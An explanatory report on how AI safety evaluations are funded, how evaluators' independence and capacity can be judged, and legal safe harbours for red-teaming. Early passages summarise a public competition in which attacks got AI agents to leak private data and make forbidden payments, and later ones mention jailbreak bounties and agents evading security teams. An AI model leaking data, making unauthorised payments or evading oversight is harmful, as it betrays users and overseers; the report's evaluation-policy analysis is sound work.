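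Prizes work best when many people can try at once and judges can easily tell who succeeded. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a public competition to make AI agents break their rules, with prizes worth about $170,000. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, in 44 scenarios modelled on real uses. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, for example by getting agents to reveal private data or make forbidden payments.

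Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules they were tested on within 10 to 100 attack attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Larger or more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and giving a model more computing time didn't help much. Those models are old now, so the results are weak evidence of how well current agents would resist attacks, but they are a good reason to test a capable new model's defences rather than assume it has them.

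The competition was cheap for its size. At $100 an hour, $170,000 would pay for 1,700 hours of work, less than an hour per participant. The $170,000 excludes model usage and the cost of running the competition. Participants also had reasons other than money to take part, such as reputation and fun, which a funder can't count on for duller tasks.

The success rate of about 3% covers both experts and beginners, including attackers who kept repeating something that had already failed, so it doesn't measure a skilled attacker's chance of success. A sponsor who wants to know how strong a defence is needs to record how long the best participants took and what they tried. The successful attacks remain useful because the researchers turned a selection of them into a benchmark that others can run on later models.

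Prizes can also pay for new tests. In SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks, about 100 entries competed for $250,000, and eight won. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that three winners, including Cybench, a test of hacking skills, received $50,000 each. Judges looked at how clearly an entry assessed safety, how useful progress on it would be and how easily others could score it.

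But competitors had to build their benchmarks before they knew whether they would be paid. If building one costs $100,000, as designing 20 tasks does in the Heron budget, even a first prize would cover only half of that. That favours university groups whose salaries someone else already pays. A sponsor could reduce this problem by giving small grants to promising entrants halfway through the competition.

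### The prize for inspections between AI companies

Tallinn's inspection prize uses the same method for a much harder purpose, getting frontier AI companies to inspect each other's security under independent supervision.

The prize fund could be anywhere from $5 million to $20 million, because Tallinn will add $1 to his first $5 million for every $2 from other donors, up to a limit. If others contribute x million dollars, with x no higher than 10, the total in millions is

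P = 5 + x + x/2

The prize has no deadline or formal application, but a company can ask in advance whether its plan would qualify. The Survival and Flourishing Fund will also consider grants for planned inspections, which would help pay to organise them before any prize is awarded.

Rival companies have staff who know where AI systems tend to break, so they could be excellent inspectors. But they are also the people a company least wants to give access to its unreleased models. An independent supervisor might help by controlling what the inspectors can see and take away.

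The money alone probably won't persuade a large company. OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, and the $20 million prize is less than 0.4% of that. The prize could still matter to employees who already want an inspection and need a budget and a reason to raise the idea. Its main weakness is that two companies might arrange a brief, superficial inspection and claim the reward. To prevent this, the rules would need to require a minimum level of access and a report from the supervisor on what the inspectors could check.

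### Matching the method to the work

Suppose a graduate student needs $8,000 of model usage to test a new attack on AI agents. A small, fast grant is the obvious choice, because most such ideas will fail and the funder can afford the failures if each costs so little. *BlueDot Impact's We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* says most of its early grants paid for computing and model usage, including for people running evaluations. BlueDot can't send money to some countries, including India and China, so a student there would need a regrantor elsewhere. Proposals on Manifund are public, so describing a new attack there in detail could help people misuse it before developers have fixed the problem.

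A team of ten that wants to test models for five years needs something quite different. At $500,000 per employee, the rough assumption used earlier for METR, it would cost $5 million a year. An average grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round would cover 11% of one year. The team would also have to apply again every year, and with a 57% chance each time it would win five rounds in a row only about 6% of the time. (A team that has won once would surely do better than that, but it still couldn't promise anyone a five-year job.)

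An invited grant is therefore the best basis for the team's budget. The funder could commit three years of funding at the start and decide on the remaining two by the end of the second year, so nobody has to look for another job while waiting to hear. Because an invited team hasn't competed for its grant, the funder should pay a few outside experts to review its work before that decision. Smaller grants from other programmes can pay for particular projects.

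Heron's developer wants a single test before releasing the model next month, so it should use a contract. A six-month funding round would end too late, and a prize might not attract a suitable tester in time. The contract should specify which version the testers get, how many attempts and tokens they can use, and what they can publish. The developer should pay part of the fee at the start and the rest when it receives the report, regardless of the findings. Negotiating these terms could take most of the month, so the developer would do better to sign a standing agreement with a tester while Heron is still in training and leave only the dates and tasks to settle later.

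## Checking whether an evaluator is independent of its funders

If Heron's developer hires a tester, the developer chooses the tester, negotiates the terms and pays the fee. Customers and regulators then have to decide whether to trust a report that the company paid for. A tester funded by donations takes no fee from the company, but may still rely on it for access to the model and free credits. Its donors may also own shares in the company or in a competitor.

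In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define an independent evaluator as one that can choose its methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies its computing and access. Under their definition, the evaluator also needs the means to run its tests, repeat them and sustain that work.

### Five questions about a report

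| Question | What to find out | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Fees, grants and free usage, with each source's share of income | One source provides most of the income, or nobody will give the shares |
| Who chose the evaluator? | Who made the choice, and which other evaluators they considered | The company approached several and published one report |
| Who controls access? | The model version, time, computing and staff on offer, and who can withdraw them | The developer can end access whenever it likes |
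| Who can delay or edit publication? | Review periods and the permitted reasons for cuts | The developer can remove a finding because it is unfavourable |
| Who benefits financially from the result? | Shares, future contracts, related products and fundraising | The lead tester owns shares in the developer |

Each set of answers applies to only one report, because the answers can change from job to job. METR can test a commercially available model however it likes, but it works under an agreement when it tests inside OpenAI. Some of the answers are in donor lists, contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies, and the evaluator may provide the rest. If it won't, it is better to record the missing answers as "unknown" than as "no conflict".

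No single fact establishes whether an evaluator is independent. Taxpayers fund UK AISI, yet it couldn't properly check the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness that the institute's red team had found, but the public had no confirmation from UK AISI that the final version worked.

Designing the test doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which Kenya's AI safety institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. In the twelve African projects the researchers examined, evaluators who controlled the design but not the computing, data and model access were at most partially independent.

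An academic with an ordinary paid account might give good answers to almost all of the questions, but she may learn little about what the model can do behind its filters, and she may hope to work for the developer next year. One bad answer can also outweigh four good ones. For example, it hardly matters who paid for a report if the developer can block it.

### METR's rules and its free usage

METR takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, so an executive can't simply fund it through a charity.

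METR used to be more open to donations from employees. A co-founder wrote that it was open to them as long as none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of its funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other professions often treat a client as a possible threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Many employees giving separately are less of a threat than one client, but half of METR's funding was still a high limit. METR's current conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in the affected report.

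The free usage is harder to judge. METR calls it significant but doesn't state its value. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls for the funded period, but consider company credits only partly under the evaluator's control because the provider can withdraw them.

METR spends $17.5 million a year by a rough estimate, so credits worth 10% of its budget would be $1.75 million. That would buy 175,000 attempts at UK AISI's average of $10 each, but fewer than 6,000 at Epoch's limit of $300. Credits could become a large part of an evaluator's resources as its tasks get longer. METR could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the credits' value at list prices and the share from each company.

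Donors could replace the credits a company provides for its public models, but they couldn't buy access to an unreleased one. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes past informal arrangements in which companies gave METR credits and some non-public access without any formal commitment. An evaluator in that position may worry that it will lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

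METR has published many findings that companies might dislike, including vulnerabilities in the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is good evidence that pressure hasn't silenced it, though outsiders can't know what, if anything, it left out. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that the four companies METR assessed had a say over non-public evidence through an approval process. METR's own confidentiality rules also limit what outsiders can check. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for subjects that include funding and relationships with AI companies. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with.

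An evaluator that refuses company money may still be biased towards alarming results. Many of METR's donors worry about AI, so such results could help its fundraising. METR's record offers some reassurance here too. In its randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result that does little to support alarm about AI.

### Epoch AI's clients and its largest donor

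Epoch AI does paid work for AI companies and names them publicly. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the development of FrontierMath for OpenAI and a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data. For Google DeepMind, Epoch evaluated models in 2025 and tested a maths system on FrontierMath in 2026. It has also evaluated models for xAI and run a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. Epoch therefore compares models from its current or former clients.

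The list gives no amounts for this work and may omit jobs worth less than $30,000, so readers can't use it to calculate how much Epoch depends on OpenAI. It does give amounts for nearly all the larger donations. Coefficient Giving provided about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million listed since 2022, or 96%. These figures exclude an undisclosed amount from Schmidt Sciences and all client payments. Losing Coefficient would almost certainly hurt Epoch more than losing any other funder. Coefficient doesn't sell a model that Epoch tests, but it can influence which questions Epoch has the money to study.

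When Epoch considers a client, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything publishable. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't accidentally subsidise its clients. Both rules are sensible, but readers still need to know whether a contract lets the client delay publication, because editorial independence alone doesn't rule that out.

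Epoch AI also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that they would pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. A favourable result for one model will probably have very little effect on a diversified portfolio, but Epoch AI could make the conflict easier to assess by naming any developer whose shares it holds directly. Its clients also include the investment fund Sequoia Capital Global Equities and part of the investment firm Bridgewater, both of which might profit from learning about AI progress before others do.

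Epoch's behavior when a result matters to a client is better evidence of its independence than a list of rules. In its Erdős tests, Epoch disqualified one of GPT-6 Astra's solutions for exceeding the cost limit and disclosed its own pricing mistake. Outsiders can also check the proofs by computer, so they don't need to trust Epoch's motives as much.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

Epoch was less open about its earlier work with OpenAI. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a benchmark of original maths problems with unpublished answers, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day.

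Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about OpenAI's involvement. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained about this on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

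Besiroglu also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch soon explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. For a hold-out set of 50, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model does much better on the other 250 than on the hold-out set, it may have learned their answers.

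Fifty problems are only enough to detect a large advantage, though. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both sets, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points. So a company could gain an undetected advantage of several points from having seen the solutions.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released version of o3 solved about 10% of them when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that doesn't prove anything improper about the earlier score, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. The trouble was that OpenAI announced an impressive score before most readers could have known that it had paid for the test or seen most of the answers.

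Epoch now lists its larger AI company clients and says it will disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. This addresses the secrecy, but a company can still commission a benchmark and own its questions. The Erdős benchmark uses unsolved problems, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to see.

Dangerous-capability tests usually can't use public questions like these. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes confidential testing in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and government evaluators. If the technology works as described, a tester wouldn't have to rely on a verbal promise of confidentiality. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests planting recognisable data in a test so evaluators can later check whether a model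 was trained on it.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Donations can also come from money tied to the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI. If the foundation owns little else, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce its wealth by almost 10%, which would give it a financial reason to prefer reassuring findings about OpenAI, even if its staff care deeply about safety. METR's rule would presumably exclude any grant from the foundation directed by someone who still works at OpenAI.

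Several other major funders invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to the company's announcement. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which Manifund identifies as an earlier name of Macroscopic. Moskovitz and his wife still held shares in late 2025. The announcement shows only that the others invested in 2021, so an evaluator should ask whether they still hold their shares.

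How much a stake matters depends on its size relative to the donor's wealth. In late 2025, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Moskovitz and his wife roughly 0.25% of their fortune and foundation assets. A stake that small seems very unlikely to change what they fund, though a much larger one might.

METR receives money through Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and from Schmidt Sciences, and it reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Its funding ban covers employees of frontier AI companies, but the published wording doesn't mention shareholders. The fund's 2025 recommendation was small relative to METR's budget, so Tallinn probably had little financial influence over METR. Still, METR could mention such ties in its reviews of Anthropic and in reports on Anthropic's competitors, since an Anthropic shareholder might benefit from bad news about OpenAI.

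Coefficient Giving by default donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to charity, which removes most of the financial motive from those investments. But this policy doesn't necessarily cover shares that Moskovitz bought earlier, and Coefficient may still want the companies it invested in to succeed.

Astralis goes further in some ways. According to Manifund, it refuses money from AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. This makes it a useful donor for an evaluator that needs to criticise both a developer and a government institute. As with METR, though, its rules may not exclude someone who owns a lot of AI shares.

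### The case for charging AI companies

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee but refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. It takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in one of these organisations has to stay out of its evaluation.

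There is a good case for charging companies for evaluations. Fees grow with the number of tests companies want, so an evaluator doesn't have to persuade a foundation to fund each new hire. A contract can also guarantee access, which METR's early informal arrangements did not. And it seems odd to ask charities to cover testing costs that companies can easily afford.

A tester may try to please its client. A fixed fee prevents the client from paying extra for a good result, but the tester may still want next year's contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis and recurring problems in other industries where companies chose their own auditors. It therefore recommends that no single client provide a material share of an auditor's revenue.

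With so few frontier companies, it is difficult for an evaluator to keep each client's share of its revenue below the two common thresholds. An evaluator with six equal clients and no other income gets about 17% from each, which is above both. To bring each client down to 10%, it would need to earn at least 40% of its revenue elsewhere. Apollo's tools for monitoring coding agents and Gray Swan's products for ordinary companies could provide some of that revenue.

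Such products can create a different conflict. A firm that tests a developer's monitoring and also sells monitoring tools might find more problems if it hopes to sell the developer those tools, or fewer if the developer already uses them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a strict boundary between auditing and other services such as consulting. For a small firm, that may mean refusing to sell its product to companies it audits.

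An evaluator that refuses fees is still under pressure to keep a developer happy, because it can lose its access. METR's practice of refusing fees is probably still safer for a public judgement about whether a company is in control of its agents. A paid contractor seems fine for finding bugs before release, when the developer has its own reasons to want to know about problems.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

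Many proposals for reform come from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage launched it in January 2026, and Fortune covered the launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explains that the institute mainly wants to enable and encourage auditing and isn't trying to become the auditor. AVERI also led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

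AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, including donations from AI company employees, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. METR would have had to refuse those donations. Such donations matter less for a think tank than for an organisation that judges a particular model, but AVERI helps shape rules that the donors' employers may have to follow. Staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all four organisations could benefit from more demand for audits or AI insurance. The same five questions therefore apply to the paper's recommendations, though these interests aren't a reason to dismiss it.

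The paper wants research on ways to pay auditors without direct dependence on the companies they audit, and calls for progress by the end of 2026. Its suggestions have different weaknesses:

| Who pays | Why it might help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may exclude or cap the losses from the worst accidents |
| A fund run by a regulator | The developer can't withhold the fee | The government may put pressure on the tester |
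| Business customers in high-stakes sectors | They depend on the model being safe | They may care more about reliability than about misuse by others |
| The whole industry, through a levy | Each company has less influence over the payment | An industry body may prefer lenient testers |

A levy as small as 0.03% would raise $30 million a year if frontier companies had $100 billion in combined revenue, enough for the six full audits in the earlier estimate. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a similar pool, with the Frontier Model Forum gathering the first contributions from its founding members. Using an existing industry body would make the pool quicker to start, but the companies' own body would control the money unless someone else chose the testers.

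Pooling the fees helps most if companies also lose the power to choose. Suppose Heron is unsafe, and each available tester has a 20% chance of missing the problem. An assigned tester misses it one time in five. If the developer can quietly try five testers and publish the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses it is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%

This assumes that the testers' mistakes are independent. Each tester could be honest, because the bias would come from the developer's choice of report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that companies pay for the evaluation without choosing the evaluator. If that isn't possible, requiring the developer to disclose every tester it hired would at least reveal the selection.

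Someone still has to make the assignments. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the US Congress created after Enron and other accounting scandals to oversee the auditors of public companies. The nonprofit could accredit testers, inspect their work and remove those that did it badly. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence on which way of paying testers works best, so it would make sense to try assignment on a few AI models before building a large institution.

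### Disclosure and the right to publish

Testers and developers can improve their contracts without waiting for a new payment system. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI, formed the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and rules out payment that depends on an evaluation's result.

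AEF-1 also covers the working conditions of a test. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must also control the test's scope and methods and how it presents the results. A tester given only a week and a fixed list of questions might fail the standard even if it met the financial rules.

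Evaluators helped write AEF-1, the standard that applies to them. METR's *Careers*, for instance, mentions the organisation's contribution. Evaluators know which conditions matter in practice, but they may prefer rules that their own organisations can easily meet. AEF-1 also can't make a developer offer better access, so a small tester that insists on every condition may lose the job to one that doesn't.

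Disclosure is useful only if it is specific. "We receive support from AI companies" gives a reader almost no information, whereas "OpenAI provided 12% of our income and $400,000 in credits this year" would allow a comparison. Disclosure also has to accompany the result. Readers had been judging FrontierMath for about six weeks before Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role in the benchmark.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators, because people who work with the same developer for years may become too comfortable with it. It also warns that a developer with too much control over testers' access, notes or records could damage the credibility of their work. Some control over notes is reasonable when they contain secrets, and a third party could hold a copy that neither side can alter.

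Publication terms should set how long the developer can take to review a report and what it can remove. If Heron goes on sale in 30 days and the developer has 90 days to review the findings, customers may use Heron for two months before they see the findings. Ten working days would usually be enough to correct factual errors and identify confidential details. After that, the tester should be free to publish even if the developer hasn't replied.

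*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends recording the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record with the auditor's response. The tester should also be able to say that it removed something and whether the removal weakens a conclusion. For Heron, the developer should agree to these terms before the test begins, because it will have much less reason to accept them after seeing a bad result.

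## Finding out what limits an evaluator's capacity

Even a tester with good publication terms and plenty of money may be unable to test Heron before its release. Capacity here means the number of tests an organisation can complete well and in time to affect a decision. A thorough report that arrives a month after launch doesn't count towards capacity for the launch decision, though it may still influence how the developer handles its next model.

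METR is one of the field's strongest evaluators, but it acknowledges that it doesn't yet run evaluations with the consistent scale, reliability and speed they would need for a formal role in regulation (*Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, job advert, 2026).

METR's publication dates give some idea of how fast it works. It published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports take longer. It published its review of the February report's section on automated AI research on 8 May, and its review of the same section in the August report on 5 November. Each came out nine to fourteen weeks after the report. METR had raised $71 million by August, but the second review was no faster than the first. METR also published another review and its test of OpenAI's monitoring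 in the same few weeks, so the second review's timing doesn't show that the money was wasted.

### Finding the scarcest input

An evaluator needs several things at once, and the scarcest one sets its capacity. If it has an amount aᵢ of each input, and one test uses uᵢ of it, the number of tests it can complete is

N = the smallest of the ratios aᵢ / uᵢ

Suppose an evaluator wants to spend a year running tests like Heron's:

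| Input | Available this year | Needed for one test | Tests possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $4.2 million | $420,000 | 10 |
| Core staff | 24 person-months | 4 person-months | 6 |
| Developers' permission | 3 models | 1 model | 3 |

It can complete three tests. If a donor doubles its cash, it could pay for 20 tests but would still complete three. If developers agree to five more tests, staff become the limit and it completes six. (Over several years it can turn cash into staff, so the calculation works best for short periods.)

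Few evaluators could fill in such a table precisely, but each kind of shortage leaves different evidence:

| Limit | Evidence that identifies it | Whether money would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | People, tasks and permission are ready for a particular test, but nobody can pay for it | Yes, almost at once |
| Skilled staff | Jobs stay open for months, or the same few people hold up every project | Partly, and slowly |
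| Computing | Attempts hit the token limit while success rates are still rising | Yes, unless the developer caps usage |
| Tasks | The best models pass nearly everything | Yes, after months of work |
| Access | Testers wait for a model, or get the wrong version or too little time | Rarely |
| Security | Developers withhold sensitive models, or the evaluator shuts down systems after an attack | Mostly |
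| Authority | Officials or executives get the results in time and ignore them | Hardly at all |

An evaluator has an incentive to tell funders that it lacks money, so a funder could ask about the last ten tests the evaluator declined, delayed or cut short, and why. If seven were waiting for a developer's permission, a larger grant is probably the wrong remedy.

### Hiring at METR and in government

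A shortage of money can also cause a shortage of people. In an undated appeal to donors, METR called hiring excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint on doing more and better work. It said fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree, because AI companies were offering "skyrocketing" pay. Donors have since provided much more money, but METR's chief executive has still reported trouble finding researchers, so money was part of the problem but probably not all of it.

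METR's advertised pay has risen. In 2024 METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. In early 2026 it offered $250,000 to $450,000 for a research post and was open to paying exceptional people much more, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. The advert for running evaluations, online in August, gave a range of $286,000 to $503,000. Because these are different jobs, the figures don't measure the rise exactly. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies, but they can also offer shares, which a nonprofit can't.

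Raising pay for new people can be expensive if existing staff expect the same. Suppose an evaluator pays each of its 35 employees $350,000 and has to offer $450,000 to recruit five more. The five salaries cost $2.25 million, and giving everyone else the extra $100,000 costs another $3.5 million, so each new person costs $1.15 million a year. A grant that seems large enough for a dozen researchers might therefore pay for only five.

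A funder can find out whether pay is the problem by asking about failed recruitment. If ten people got offers and six chose an AI company for the money, higher salaries would help. If only two of 500 applicants were good enough, paying those two more wouldn't increase the number of qualified candidates. Training programmes might, but not within a month. Recruitment also takes time from staff who are already scarce. METR's process can include a coding test, a take-home task, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, all of which someone has to assess.

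Salary ranges don't show how many people leave, which can matter as much as hiring. If an evaluator hires h people a year and loses a share q of its staff each year, its size eventually settles at h/q. An evaluator with 35 employees that loses 20% of them a year has to hire seven people a year to stay the same size. A funder should ask how many people left in the past two years and where they went. Someone who leaves for a developer's safety team may still do useful testing, but the outside evaluator has lost that capacity.

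Government institutes have a harder problem because they can't simply match an offer. UK AISI's pay ceiling for most staff is £145,000 (about $194,000), well below the bottom of METR's latest range. More funding would let the institute create more posts, but not pay more for each one unless the government raised the ceiling.

American officials describe similar difficulties. Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that CAISI would benefit from more resources and that testing experts were especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more at a company, FedScoop reported. The temporary "tours of duty" he suggested could work, since some people will accept lower pay for a while, but they mean high turnover. If people stay for two years on average, about half leave each year, and a centre that can hire ten a year will settle at about 20 staff.

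Transformer reports that many consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and that its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work. But CAISI struggles to find enough others like him, and money can't reassure recruits who saw the White House remove a new director within days.

### METR's shortage of long tasks

Like UK AISI, METR estimates models' time horizons, but it uses a 50% success rate where UK AISI uses 80%. It needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26.

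The extra tasks reduced the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the range fell from 4.4 times METR's central estimate to 2.3 times. But models kept improving, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set. It had just tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could only say that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. Unlimited computing would not have solved this problem, because an evaluator learns little about how much further a model could go by rerunning it on tasks it usually passes.

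New funding can fix this, but not quickly. In the August advert, METR said that its current measure was close to saturation and that it expected to run a replacement, Time Horizon 2.0, on models over the next 6 to 18 months.

The risk is that models outgrow the new tasks too. If models can now do tasks of length H, and that length doubles every d months, tasks of length L stay hard for about

u = d · log₂(L / H)

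months. Take H as 16 hours and d as four months, roughly the pace UK AISI reported in May 2026 for a related measure. Tasks that take a person 40 hours would stay hard for only about five months. If they took six months to build, they would be out of date before anyone used them. Tasks of 128 hours would stay hard for a year, leaving six months of use.

With the earlier assumptions of $100 an hour and five attempts per task, human baselines for 30 tasks of 128 hours each would cost $1.92 million, which METR could afford. However, each attempt takes 16 full working days, and people with the right skills may be able to spare only a day or two a week. Hiring more people to work in parallel wouldn't shorten the individual attempts.

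Some designs avoid most of the human work. METR and Epoch AI created MirrorCode, which asks agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR reports that current agents can complete some of these tasks, which would take people weeks. Tasks with easily checked results are a good way to extend a test without much human work, but they cover only some abilities. METR found that agents did much worse on challenges that needed strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an adversary. A set of only programming tasks could therefore exaggerate how well an agent would evade a company's security team.

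A funder who wants to relieve this shortage should continuously fund tasks well beyond what current models can do. A single large grant made after a test saturates will usually arrive about a year too late.

### Computing and access that money can't buy

Extra money for computing is most useful to people outside the large evaluators. In mid-2025, Anthropic's programme for outside safety researchers gave them $1,000 in credits, and sometimes more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). A $1,000 credit would pay for 100 attempts at $10 each, but only three at Epoch's limit of $300 per attempt. A small grant could easily multiply that budget.

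A developer may limit how much a tester can use an unreleased model, however much the tester can pay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, includes answers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta about their outside testers. All three capped testers' usage, though at higher limits than ordinary customers get. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access before a release was between two and three weeks.

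Suppose Heron's developer allows a tester 500 million tokens a day for 14 days, or 7 billion in total. Running UK AISI's set of 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could take almost 18 billion. The tester would have to stop early, use fewer tasks or lower the token limit per attempt, any of which could make Heron look safer than it is. A grant would not fix this, but the developer could quickly do so by raising the cap.

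The timing of access matters too. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 after the company had deployed it widely to its own staff. Meta's testers finished before broad internal use of Muse Spark. Both groups may have finished in time to inform a decision about public release, but OpenAI's testers were too late to inform one about internal use, regardless of the quality of their work.

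Many developers seem to give outside testers no access before release. Z.ai said it had not commissioned any outside testing before releasing the model in the index, and the institute found no public mention of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral commissioning any. Testers can examine models from some of these companies once the weights are public, but by then the company can't take the model back.

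### Legal protection for outside researchers

Anyone with an account can attack a model that is on sale, but doing so may break the developer's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how this discourages research. Companies ban users from getting around safeguards, and can close their accounts or sue them if they do. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. An academic who loses her account may be unable to do any other work on that model, so she has a reason to study something less sensitive.

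Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises, which they call safe harbours. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Among other things, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and keep dangerous details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In the United States, this would mainly protect them from civil claims under laws against unauthorised computer access and getting around copyright protections. A company can't promise immunity from criminal charges, so some tests, such as asking an image model for illegal pictures, would still be risky.

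The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Or it could offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspends, and restore the accounts of genuine researchers. Researchers need this protection as well as a promise not to sue, because a company can still end a project by closing an account.

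One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who broke the reporting rules or sold an attack would lose it. This seems adequate for most testing, but it is less convincing for a working method of getting weapons instructions. Judging someone's conduct afterwards could be too late in that case, and a company might reasonably require approval in advance.

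Companies have adopted parts of the idea. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the wording left some doubt about what was covered. Meta and Anthropic had protections for security research in 2024, but kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues particularly objected to that condition, because a company could use it to withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings were embarrassing.

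*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. It concluded that they would still prohibit research on breaking through safeguards, whether or not researchers called it red-teaming, and proposed a standard addition that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. The paper concentrated on general terms and usage policies, so its conclusion may be too broad for companies with a separate safe harbour. Even then, researchers may well give up if they have to reconcile two documents from the same company.

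HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no AI developer that had signed up. OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't answered CyberScoop's questions by publication.

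Developers have been more willing to pay for attacks on their own terms. The Future of Life Institute lists rewards of $25,000 from OpenAI for an attack that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biology questions, and up to $35,000 from Anthropic for a new universal attack. Both programmes required confidentiality agreements, so a bounty can permit an attack and still keep the public from learning how well the safeguards held up. Google, by contrast, let researchers choose when to disclose a flaw if they gave the company notice. Meta's programme covered privacy and security problems with its AI, such as extracting training data.

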